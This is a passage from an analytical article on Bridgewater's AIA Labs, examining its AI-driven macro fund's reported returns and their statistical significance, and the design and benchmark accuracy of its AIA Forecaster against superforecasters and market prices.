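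The obvious substitute for a control group is data from other countries and decades, and Jensen thinks machines are better than people at finding patterns in it. But a country that raised tariffs in 1930 differs from one that raised them in 2018 in many ways that nobody recorded. Unrecorded differences also caused problems for matching methods in LaLonde's job-training data, even though researchers had thousands of people to choose from.

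Bridgewater has unusually good records. It says that its data cover every major economy, go back centuries, and are "bitemporally-modeled", meaning that each figure is stored with both the period it describes and the date it became known. The second date matters because governments often revise their growth figures months after first publishing them. A fair test of how a strategy would have traded in May 2008 has to use the figures investors had then, not later revisions. The firm also has decades of written reasoning by its own investors, which an AI company could not easily obtain.

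People still do some of the work, despite the talk of a fully artificial investor. Jensen told Basak that they would help with risk management, acquiring data and executing trades. The Wealth Advisor also said humans would control risk, with a manual "kill switch" if necessary, but it said the AI executes trades. Basak's account is probably more accurate, since she interviewed Jensen. A person who cuts a position before a crash or finds a cheaper way to trade changes the return, and outsiders can't separate that contribution from the AI's.

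### Markets as a test of intelligence

AIA Labs also calls markets "an essential benchmark" for evaluating AGI and encouraging its development. Sekhon used nearly the same words when he announced his move to DeepMind, and as co-founder he may well have helped write both statements.

The argument starts from the idea that a market is already a kind of superintelligence. Prices combine what many traders know, so the market processes information better than any one person could. Because traders keep adapting, trading has no permanent solution or maximum score. The future also differs from the past, so a model can't succeed by memorising past data. A model that keeps making money must therefore understand why prices move.

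Bridgewater writes that "mathematical theorems" prove the first step, but it names none. The claim also seems to conflict with the firm's account of its own history. If prices were always more accurate than any investor's judgment, its investors could not have earned alpha by hand for decades. A weaker claim, that prices are usually hard to beat but sometimes wrong, is more believable and is enough for the rest of the argument.

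The point about saturation is the strongest. Models have reached the top of one AI test after another, which can't happen to a market in the same way. But the market stays hard because it adapts, and that also makes scores difficult to compare. A fund that earned 10% of alpha in 2012 and a fund that earned 10% in 2026 faced different rivals, so the equal scores don't show equal ability. Alpha is also relative, because before costs one investor's gain over the market is another's shortfall. If every large fund ran the same brilliant model, none would earn alpha with it, and the model would look worthless on this benchmark.

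AIA Labs can test its models quickly on past prices, but the models may have memorised what happened. For example, text from 2024 used to train an LLM would include reports that Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. If researchers ask the LLM which bank shares to sell in February 2023, a good answer may come from memory rather than judgement. This is foreknowledge bias, in which information from after the forecast date makes a model look more skilled than it is. Live trading avoids the bias because future prices can't be in the training data, but it is a slower test.

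The last step, from profit to understanding, is the weakest. Trend-following funds buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, with no theory of why. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026) appeared alongside a report that such funds were profiting from that year's sell-off in government bonds. A fund can also earn steady money by selling insurance against crashes, and its results will look skilful every year until a crash comes. That strategy comes close to hacking the market benchmark, which Bridgewater says nobody can do, because it raises the score without the skill that the score is supposed to measure.

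### The problem of noise

The more basic difficulty is that luck moves returns far more than it moves exam marks. Investors measure this with volatility, the standard deviation of a fund's yearly returns. The average return over *T* years has a standard error, which is the typical size of the gap between a measured average and the true one. It equals the volatility σ divided by the square root of *T*. The distance of a record from zero, counted in standard errors, is therefore

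$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma / \sqrt{T}} = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\sqrt{T}$$

where α is the average yearly alpha. Researchers often ask for a distance of two before they take an effect seriously, because a fund with no skill would do that well only about 2% of the time.

A very good fund might have alpha of 10% a year and volatility of 10%. After one year, its alpha would be one standard error from zero. A fund with no skill and the same volatility would make 10% or more in about one year out of six, so a single year is very weak evidence of skill. Setting *t* to 2 gives √*T* = 2, or four years. Even then, a skilled fund has only an even chance of having reached that threshold, because it may have been unlucky. If the alpha is 5%, it takes 16 years.

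Looking at the returns more often doesn't help. The same fund earns about 0.83% a month with monthly volatility of about 2.9%. Over 48 months the standard error is 0.42%, and the average is again two standard errors from zero. What helps is making more bets that don't depend on one another, and a macro fund, which trades on the fortunes of whole economies, has few of those. A single tariff announcement can move shares, bonds and currencies on the same afternoon. If *N* bets of equal size all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much information as this number of separate bets:

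$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

A hundred positions with a modest correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to only 4.8 independent ones, so they are a much narrower test than they appear to be.

Live evidence accumulates slowly, but relying on historical data instead risks overfitting, which means finding a rule that fits the accidents of the past and fails afterwards. If a machine tries 1,000 worthless rules on 20 years of data, about 23 of them will have average returns more than two standard errors above zero by luck. The best will typically be more than three above, which at 10% volatility looks like alpha of around 7% a year. A team of people might take years to think up 1,000 rules, while an artificial investor could do it in an afternoon, so the scale that attracts Bridgewater to the idea also makes overfitting a bigger problem.

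AIA Labs requires its systems to explain their reasoning, so that staff can reject rules that make no economic sense. This should remove the silliest patterns, although LLMs are very good at producing plausible explanations for almost anything. Long records from many countries offer more chances for a false rule to fail. The best defence is trading with real money, which the firm also emphasises, but the earlier calculation about the four years also applies here.

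### The trial and the launch

In late 2023 Bridgewater gave the strategy about $100 million of existing clients' money from the Pure Alpha fund to trade, "to ensure the technology works", as Basak put it. The trial lasted about seven months before clients invested in the strategy separately. A trial of that length could reveal faulty data feeds or a system that placed absurd trades, but it was much too short to show alpha. After seven months, even the excellent fund in the illustration would have had an alpha only about three-quarters of a standard error from zero.

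The new fund, usually called AIA Macro, opened on 1 July 2024 with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, according to Basak. Bridgewater's figure for the same day is $1.6 billion "in nominal terms". Neither Basak nor Bridgewater explained the difference. It may come from counting promised money or from different ways of stating a fund's size.

The fund then grew quickly, raising more than $5 billion by the start of 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*). Six months later it managed about $4.5 billion (Sen, 2026, *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*). The fund made money in between, so either some clients withdrew or the amount raised was never the same as the amount under management.

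### The returns so far

All the published returns come from unnamed people who had seen the figures. Hedge funds rarely publish results themselves. The table compares AIA Macro with Pure Alpha.

| Period | AIA Macro | Pure Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Trial began late in the year | −7.6% |
| 2024 | No separate figure (see below) | 11.3% |
| 2025 | 11% | 34% |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
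| 2026 to late September | 16.4% | 18.4% |

Sen reported that AIA Macro gained 11.9% in 2025 up to 29 December, while Kumar and Institutional Investor both reported 11% for the whole year. The fund may have fallen slightly in the last two trading days, or Kumar's and Institutional Investor's sources may have left off the decimal. The 2026 figures for the first half come from Sen, and those for the first nine months come from Hedgeweek, which took them from Reuters. AIA Macro's nine-month figure ends on 29 September. The fund gained about 7.7% in the third quarter, when a fall in AI-related shares hurt many other funds.

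Press reports don't give a separate 2024 return for AIA Macro, but they allow an estimate. In July 2026, Sen put the average yearly return since the launch at 11.3%, and three months later Hedgeweek put it at 13.2%. Both date the launch to late 2023, although clients' money arrived only in July 2024. The rise in the average supports the earlier date, because a good quarter lifts the average of a short record more than that of a long one. With a July 2024 start, the same quarter would have raised the average to about 13.7%, while a start around December 2023 fits the reported 13.2%. On that basis, the strategy gained roughly 8% to 12% between the start of the trial and the end of 2024.

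The published average therefore seems to include the months when the strategy traded only $100 million, and small sums are easier to trade without moving prices. Firms also tend to open funds after trials that went well and quietly drop the others, which creates a selection effect. An average that starts in July 2024 would be a better measure.

Institutional Investor lists the fund as "AIA Labs 15". The 15 is probably its target volatility in per cent, because the same publication lists the flagship version of Pure Alpha as "Pure Alpha 18 Percent", and Bridgewater calls that version its 18% volatility strategy. If the fund's volatility is 15%, its return of 13.2% a year over about 2.8 years is roughly 1.5 standard errors above zero.

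That estimate favors the fund, because it counts the whole return as alpha. A fund earns interest on its spare cash, and American short-term rates were around 4% or higher for most of 2024 and 2025. Subtracting four percentage points a year leaves 9.2%, which is about one standard error from zero. It would take more than ten years of such returns to reach two standard errors. If the fund's volatility was nearer 10%, the return after subtracting interest is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. Bridgewater has written that its AI systems are "generating alpha". The returns are consistent with that, but a fund with no alpha might also have produced them by luck.

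### Why Pure Alpha's 34% is a poor yardstick

In 2025 the older fund, which runs mainly on human-written rules, made about three times as much as the AI fund. The comparison has several faults, some more serious than others, so it may not show that the human-written rules are better than the AI.

Differences in risk appear to explain only a small part of the gap. A fund that takes bigger positions makes more in a good year and loses more in a bad one. If the numbers in the funds' names are volatility targets, Pure Alpha takes about a fifth more risk than AIA Macro. At the same risk, AIA Macro's 11% return would have been about 13%, still far below Pure Alpha's 34%.

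The choice of year matters more. Kumar called 2025 Pure Alpha's best year ever, though Institutional Investor wrote that it was the best since 2010. The fund had returned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024. Comparing an AI fund with Pure Alpha's record at the end of 2023, when it had just lost 7.6%, would have led to the opposite conclusion. Pure Alpha's three-year and five-year averages are lower than its 2025 return, at 11% and 10% a year. In the first nine months of 2026, AIA Macro and Pure Alpha had similar raw returns, and at equal risk AIA Macro was slightly ahead, with the equivalent of 19.7% against 18.4%.

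Pure Alpha has still done better over the whole life of the AI strategy. Its 11.3% return for 2024 comes from *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha Fund Achieves 9.9% Return Amid Strategic Reforms* (2025) on GuruFocus, a stock-market website, but the figure fits the three-year average that Institutional Investor published. Together with the later returns, it implies about 23% a year from January 2024 to September 2026. AIA Macro's 13.2% would be about 16% at the same risk. The gap comes largely from one extraordinary year, and by the reasoning above, a difference of that size over less than three years could be luck.

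The two funds are also not independent. Jensen manages both, and AIA Labs inherited Pure Alpha's data and research. The lab also shares its tools with the people who run Pure Alpha, whose investment process it hopes to transform. In the terms of Sekhon's old field, Pure Alpha is a control group that receives some of the treatment. If AI research helped Pure Alpha earn its 34% return, comparing the two funds understates AI's contribution.

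Other funds offer a simpler comparison, and AIA Macro's 2025 return looks ordinary beside theirs. Macro funds gained an average of 14.96% in the first eleven months, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Sen quoted. AIA Macro tied for 26th in Kumar's list of 33 hedge funds. AQR's Apex fund, which also relies on quantitative methods, made 19.6%, and a fund from Winton, another quantitative firm, made 7.4%. These funds also take different amounts of risk, so the ranking is only rough. The S&P 500 index of American shares had risen about 17% by 29 December, but a fund that aims for alpha isn't meant to track shares.

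For a client who already owns Pure Alpha, the most useful number would be the correlation between the two funds, which the press reports don't include. A fund that makes 11% a year can be worth more than one that makes 20% if it tends to gain when the client's other investments lose. Both funds gained 8.1% in the first half of 2026, which might mean that they held similar positions or might be coincidence.

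### What Bridgewater tells investors about the risks

Bridgewater is much less confident in its legal warnings than in its account of the lab. It warns that the output of AI tools "will inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error—potentially materially so". It adds that AIA is relatively new and may have undetected defects or security weaknesses. The firm might discover some of these only after using the system in the market, and they could cause significant losses.

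Lawyers write warnings like these to protect a firm from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that anything is wrong, but they do contain some information about how the firm uses AI. In an earlier version, Bridgewater applied the warning only to the AIA strategy and said that AIA generates "the investment logic" that the fund then follows. This supports press descriptions of the fund as relying mainly on machine learning. The current version covers AI in portfolio management, trading and risk control across the firm, which fits what Bridgewater told Institutional Investor about all of its strategies benefiting, in different ways, from its progress in AI.

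Sekhon's contribution to the fund's results is hard to establish. He was the lab's chief scientist and one of its two leaders until 2026, but he had no investing responsibilities at Bridgewater, as Sen reported when Sekhon left. Jensen ran the fund. The methods Sekhon's team built presumably shaped its trades, and may have continued to during the strong third quarter of 2026, when he was already at DeepMind. His scientific work is easier to judge from the AIA Forecaster, the lab's system for predicting events, because its designers published their method and tested it on hundreds of questions with known answers.

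## How the AIA Forecaster works

The AIA Forecaster takes a yes-or-no question about the future and returns a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report that AIA Labs released that November, describes its design. Sekhon is the last of the report's 14 authors. In many sciences the head of the group is listed last, which would fit his job as chief scientist, but an author list can't show how much of the design was his.

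Ten copies of an LLM research a question separately, a supervisor looks into their disagreements, and a formula then moves the resulting probability away from 0.5. One of the test questions was whether an index of American corporate bonds would be higher on 20 August 2024 than on 21 July. The system had to answer as if it were still 21 July.

### Judgmental forecasting and the Brier score

Statistical forecasting extends patterns in tables of numbers. Judgmental forecasting estimates the probability of a future event by reasoning over news and other unstructured evidence. Alur and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know whether a property will gain value next year. The company can build a statistical model from data on similar properties. If a news article then reports that a nearby building is slowly tilting, a person can easily see that this is bad for the price, but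 the model has no variable for it.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that judgmental forecasting can work even with few past cases. Bridgewater gives the same reason for building the AIA Forecaster. The system handles only yes-or-no questions, so it can estimate the chance that inflation will pass 3% but can't forecast the inflation rate itself.

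Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

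$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when the forecaster reports the true probability. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. It is 0.25 for a fair coin toss and close to zero for a near-certain event, so scores are comparable only on the same set of questions.

If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.7, about 70 of them should happen, according to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). But calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

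Most of the comparisons below use 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. The finished system scored 0.1076 on these questions, about the same as superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The differences between designs look tiny, partly because much of every score is due to luck.

### Agents that choose their own searches

An agent is an LLM that can use tools and decide what to do next. Each of the ten agents runs on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 and whose training data ends before the test questions begin. An agent writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to choose its next query. When it has enough evidence, it gives a probability and its reasons, without seeing the other agents' work.

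Alur and colleagues published part of the model's reasoning on the bond question. According to the excerpt, the index rises in about 61% of months. Bond interest made a rise slightly more likely, but the Federal Reserve might signal that rates would stay high, which would push prices down. The model lowered its initial estimate from 0.62 to 0.60.

Earlier systems searched in a fixed order. In Halawi and colleagues' system, one model wrote all the queries at the start, a second rated and summarised the articles, and the forecasting model read the 15 most relevant summaries. The system could not follow up on a surprising detail. To measure the effect of this limitation, Alur and colleagues compared agents that searched freely with a version that used three queries written in advance. They used two commercial search services, which they called Search-A and Search-B.

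| Search service | Three queries written in advance | Agents choose their searches |
|---|---|---|
| Search-B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |
| Search-A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |

With no search at all, the score was 0.1230. These figures leave out the supervisor and the final correction. Giving the agents freedom to search improved the score by about 0.0034 with either service, and moving from Search-B to Search-A improved it by about 0.0042, so the quality of the source mattered at least as much as the agents' freedom. Search-A returns direct answers, and the authors suspected that Search-B's web pages contained too little relevant information. The best configuration also had access to Bridgewater's own news collection, but how much that collection contributed separately is unknown.

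The weakest setup scored only 0.0013 better than no search, which helps explain why earlier researchers had concluded that search doesn't help LLMs forecast. Another reason is that they often gave the model the price from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price works as a probability and already reflects the news. On the ForecastBench questions from such markets, search alone improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085. The market price alone improved it to 0.103, about 42% of that gain.

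Search made a far larger difference on live questions. In August 2025 the team ran the system on open prediction markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. The score without search is much worse than answering 0.5 every time would have produced. Nobody knew the outcomes in advance, so foreknowledge bias can't explain the gap. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. Search probably looks less valuable on ForecastBench than it is on current politics, because many ForecastBench questions resemble the bond question, where history alone gives a decent answer.

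### Why ten forecasts beat one

Two runs of the same model on the same question can end in different places. One agent may miss an important article or rely too heavily on the wrong historical average, and LLM output is partly random anyway. Averaging reduces the damage. For any *K* forecasts of the same event, with mean $\bar p$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i-o)^2 = (\bar p-o)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

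The left side is the average score of the individual forecasts, and the first term on the right is the score of their mean. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which can't be negative. The mean therefore scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, whatever the outcome. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any curve that bends upwards, such as squared error.

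Suppose three agents gave the bond question probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The index rose, so they would score 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, an average of 0.167. The mean forecast, 0.60, would score 0.16. If the index had fallen, the average score would have been 0.367 and the mean forecast's score 0.36, so averaging the forecasts improves the score by about 0.007 either way. The 0.70 forecast beat the mean, but nobody could have known beforehand which agent would score best.

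On ForecastBench, one randomly chosen forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. That gap implies that single runs typically differ from their long-run average by about seven percentage points. The median (0.1138) and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts (0.1142) did about as well as the mean of all ten.

Each additional run helps less. If the runs are independent and each has variance σ², the noise adds σ²/*K* to the expected score when *K* runs are averaged. Compared with a single run, five runs remove 80% of this added error and ten remove 90%. Alur and colleagues saw this pattern on a second benchmark of 1,610 questions, where the score fell steeply up to five forecasts and only a little more by fifteen.

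Averaging can't correct a mistake that all ten agents make. They share a model and a search service, so if the service doesn't return a crucial article, all ten will probably miss it.

Averaging runs has also improved forecasts with other models. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a paper from AIA Labs and MIT on making related forecasts agree, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that averaging ten runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 improved its score by 6.6%. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) also found gains from averaging in his own forecaster, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

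### The supervisor

A mean ignores the reasons behind the forecasts. If nine agents relied on an outdated figure and one found the correction, the mean still sides mostly with the nine. The AIA Forecaster therefore passes all ten sets of reasoning to a supervisor, another LLM agent, which works in three steps:

1. It identifies points on which the agents disagree, such as how often the index rises in a month.
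2. It runs new searches to settle them, often by looking up a historical frequency or checking a claim.
3. It gives an updated probability and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction as high, medium or low.

The new probability replaces the mean only if the confidence is high. Otherwise the mean stands.

The team also tried two simpler supervisors. One had to pick the best of the ten forecasts, and the other read all ten and wrote its own forecast without searching.

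| How the system combines ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks one | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes its own, without searching | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches, and overrides the mean only when confident | 0.1125 |

Both simpler supervisors did worse than the plain mean. When the authors read the reasoning, they found that LLMs gave too much weight to outlying opinions, which brings back the noise that averaging removes.

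The improvement from 0.1168 to 0.1125 can't all be credited to the searches, because the two supervisors differ in another way. The one that searches falls back on the mean whenever it is unsure. The mean scores 0.1140, so the supervisor's own contribution is the further 0.0015. There was no test of a supervisor that fell back on the mean but couldn't search, so the value of the searches alone is unknown.

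The supervisor's gain of 0.0015 could also be partly luck. The baseline, a single random forecast, scored 0.1199 in the supervisor experiment and 0.1182 in the averaging experiment on the same questions. That difference of 0.0017 is larger than the supervisor's gain, although single forecasts are noisier than averages.

Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary work and found it worse than a simple mean. His version could search but was given only the agents' reasoning, not their probabilities, and he does not mention a rule for falling back on the mean. Despite these differences, his result is a reason to doubt that the supervisor's small advantage carries over to other systems.

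### Why the forecasts sit too close to 0.5

Alur and colleagues found that LLMs hedge, so a model might answer 0.6 when the evidence supported something like 0.85. They thought the likely cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer cautious answers, the model could become cautious about probabilities too. Changing the model's instructions did little to help. Halawi and colleagues had earlier suggested that safety training made their system reluctant to give low probabilities.

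Other research gives this explanation mixed support. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports forecasts more cautious than market prices, with Claude Sonnet 4 especially unlikely to give extreme probabilities. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) links RLHF and similar training to overconfidence. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training rewards confident guesses. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), most models were overconfident, but two Claude models became severely underconfident when the prompt framed the forecast as a narrative. Whether forecasts are too cautious or too confident seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

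The technical report's examples of hedging are not very convincing. On the bond question, the model answered 0.60 and the index rose. But 0.60 is almost exactly the historical frequency, and one good month can't show that it was too low. In the other example, the model gave a 0.97 probability that César Cielo would keep his 50-metre freestyle world record until 20 August 2024. It lowered its estimate by a percentage point to allow for unlikely events, which does look like hedging. However, the Paris Olympics fell within the month before that date, and swimmers often break records at major meets.

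Averaging alone may cause some of the underconfidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes how many researchers found averages of human forecasts underconfident and pushed them towards 0 or 1, a step known as extremizing. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden explain why, using a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see a different toss, and both see heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Together they have seen two heads, which justifies 3/4, but the average of their forecasts is still 2/3.

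The superforecasters, who were not trained with RLHF, provide some evidence for this second explanation. Alur and colleagues found that the superforecasters' combined forecasts also improved when extremized by almost the same amount that the AIA Forecaster uses.

### Platt scaling

The last step corrects the hedging with Platt scaling, which passes a probability through a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve. The version in the AIA Forecaster is

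$$p' = \frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}}, \qquad a=\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$$

It leaves 0.5 unchanged and moves other probabilities towards 0 or 1. In the bond example, suppose the supervisor leaves a mean of 0.60 unchanged. The odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.73 gives odds of about 2.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.669. Because the index rose, the score improves from 0.16 to about 0.110. If the index had fallen, the score would have worsened from 0.36 to about 0.447.

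The possible loss (0.087) is bigger than the possible gain (0.050), so the correction helps only if such events happen often enough. With squared error, the break-even frequency is halfway between the old forecast and the new one. Events that the system puts at 0.60 must happen more than 63.4% of the time.

| Forecast | After scaling | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Break-even frequency |
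|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.669 | 0.160 → 0.110 | 0.360 → 0.447 | 63.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.813 | 0.090 → 0.035 | 0.490 → 0.660 | 75.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.917 | 0.040 → 0.007 | 0.640 → 0.841 | 85.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.010 → 0.0005 | 0.810 → 0.957 | 93.9% |

On ForecastBench, scaling improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, with the largest gains on forecasts of 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4. Scaling takes only one line of arithmetic, but it improved the score more than the supervisor did.

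The gains from the supervisor and from scaling are hard to separate. The starting point of 0.1140 is the score of the plain mean, without the supervisor, but 0.1076 is also the published score of the complete system. Either the supervisor adds nothing once the forecasts are scaled, or the 0.1076 already includes the supervisor's effect and scaling accounts for only the drop from 0.1125.

The designers took the coefficient √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden instead of fitting it to their own results, to avoid overfitting. A coefficient of 2.27 would have done best on these questions. Fitting the coefficient to the other ForecastBench questions, leaving one out at a time, gave a score of 0.1071, and fitting it to an older set of questions gave 0.1104. The fixed coefficient therefore performed well. However, the team compared several correction methods on the same questions, so knowing the answers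 may have slightly helped it choose a method.

The theory behind √3 doesn't fit this use very well. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that √3 is a good multiplier for a very large group of experts whose information overlaps only partly. Their formula gives about 1.62 for ten experts. They also showed that little or no extremizing is best when the experts have mostly the same information, as is probably the case with ten copies of one model. In the coin example, 2/3 would have been the right answer if both experts had watched the same toss.

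Neyman and Roughgarden's method also pushes the average away from the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the evidence, while Platt scaling pushes it away from 0.5. Suppose an event has a prior of 5% and the agents' evidence raises the average to 20%. With a multiplier of √3, Neyman and Roughgarden's method would raise it further, to 31%, but Platt scaling would cut it to 8%, reversing most of the increase from the agents' evidence. The best argument for using √3 in the AIA Forecaster is that it worked on the test questions.

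### When the correction hurts

Scaling worsens any forecast that is on the wrong side of 0.5. For example, if an event doesn't happen, moving its forecast from 0.60 to 0.67 increases the error. Scaling can still help overall if enough of the other forecasts are on the right side of 0.5.

The correction makes forecasts worse on average when they are already calibrated. If events forecast at 0.60 happen 60% of the time, moving those forecasts to 0.669 worsens the expected score by about 0.005. It harms overconfident forecasts more. Halawi and colleagues found their 2024 system well calibrated without any correction, and the standard calibration methods they tried didn't improve it.

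Newer models seem to need the correction less than o3 did. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same √3 scaling to forecasts by GPT-5.1, on questions from May to July 2026, the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Murphy fitted his own scaling, which gave small gains with Kimi K2.5 but no clear improvement with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both tests used different questions than the 2025 technical report did, so the models may not be the only reason the results changed. Before keeping the √3 for a new model, anyone using the AIA Forecaster would have to check that model's calibration on questions whose answers it has not seen.

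## How accurate the AIA Forecaster was

On 498 questions from a public benchmark, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and a panel of superforecasters scored 0.1110. Alur and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, their work was the first that "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the system did about as well as small groups of superforecasters working separately, mostly on questions that suit computers, and somewhat worse than market prices on a harder set.

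### The people, the markets and the questions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the word "superforecaster". In forecasting tournaments that the US government funded in the early 2010s, he and his colleagues found that a few per cent of the volunteers were consistently more accurate than the rest. Alur and colleagues point out that subject specialists are often poor forecasters even in their own field, so the experts in their claim are people who are good at forecasting in general.

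Prediction-market contracts pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%, ignoring trading costs. Anyone who thinks that is too low can buy, which pushes the price up, so prices react quickly to news. In June 2025, one market was on whether Elon Musk's company xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of the year. When Musk announced on 27 June that the release would come just after 4 July, the implied probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. To beat the market price, a forecaster has to notice something the traders have missed.

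The benchmark is ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. It is a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows when forecasters submit their answers. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program writes the dataset questions, including the one about the bond index, from records such as share prices, interest rates and chess ratings. Superforecasters and members of the public answered a sample of the questions in July 2024, and the superforecasters beat the best LLM.

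AIA Labs ran its system on the same questions in 2025, when many of the events had already happened. This kind of test, called a backtest, is much faster than waiting for new events, but the system has to behave as if it were still July 2024.

The lab also built a harder test, MarketLiquid, from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics, finance and AI that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. The team left out sports and weather, as well as markets that had been open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. It posed each market's question as of five different dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. For a market that had been open for more than three months, the dates were 90, 60, 30, 7 and 1 days before the end.

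### The main results

The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (498 questions) | Updated ForecastBench set (602) | Market questions among the 498 (76) | MarketLiquid (1,610) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 | 0.0753 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.1152 | 0.0740 | – |
| Market price | – | – | 0.0965 | 0.1106 |
| o3 without the AIA system | 0.1221 | 0.1262 | 0.1096 | 0.1324 |
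| Best earlier LLM system | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.107 | – |
| Members of the public | 0.1451 | 0.1510 | 0.1035 | – |

The clearest finding is that the AIA Forecaster's design makes it more accurate than o3 alone, the model it runs on. Its score was better by 0.0145 on the 498 questions, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.0025).

The comparison with superforecasters is closer, and the 602-question set adds less to it than it seems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's public data, points out that the superforecasters forecast only once, on 21 July 2024. Both columns therefore use the same human answers.

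The AIA Forecaster's lead also comes entirely from the dataset questions. On those 422 questions, the scores work out at about 0.113 for the system and 0.118 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters were slightly ahead on the other 76, which were market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, writes in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that dataset questions may favour LLMs because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened. It considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they more often need judgement about one-off events.

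### What "indistinguishable" means

Alur and colleagues call their system "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The gap of 0.0034 has a p-value of 0.15, so luck could easily have produced it between two equally good forecasters. That doesn't prove the two are equally good, because a test with too few questions (ten, for example) would fail to distinguish almost any two forecasters, even if one were better.

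If the p-value is one-sided, like those the Forecasting Research Institute publishes, it implies a 95% interval from about 0.003 worse than the superforecasters to about 0.010 better. Even a deficit of 0.003 is small compared with the 0.0145 gap between the AIA Forecaster and plain o3, so it is fair to say that the system was about as accurate as the superforecasters on these questions.

The real range is wider because the 498 questions are not independent. ForecastBench scores a dataset question at up to eight dates, as Dominus explains, so the 422 dataset questions may cover as few as 53 subjects. If a share price jumps in August, it will probably still be up in September, and a forecaster who missed the jump will be wrong both times. The p-value comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the questions at random to see how much the average moves. This bootstrap treated every question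 as unrelated to the others.

The human score is also noisier than readers might expect from superforecasters. Thirty-nine took part, but only about eight answered each question, and sometimes only three did. The score of 0.1110 is for their median answer. More people would probably have produced a better median, for the same reason that ten runs of the AIA Forecaster beat one.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. The AIA Forecaster's ten agents and their supervisor were closer to a team. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the objection is reasonable.

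The system's forecasts also received a final correction, Platt scaling, that the humans' did not. Alur and colleagues agreed that a fair comparison arguably needs the same correction on both sides, so they scaled the superforecasters' answers too. The AIA Forecaster stayed ahead, even when they gave the superforecasters the coefficient that suited them best in hindsight (1.72) and kept their own at √3. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the scaling, but it doesn't make the lead more certain, since they report no p-value for the scaled comparison.

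### The prices it had already seen

On the 76 market questions, the AIA Forecaster did much better than the market price. Alur and colleagues wanted to know whether the price still held any information that their system lacked, so they looked for the best weighted average of the two:

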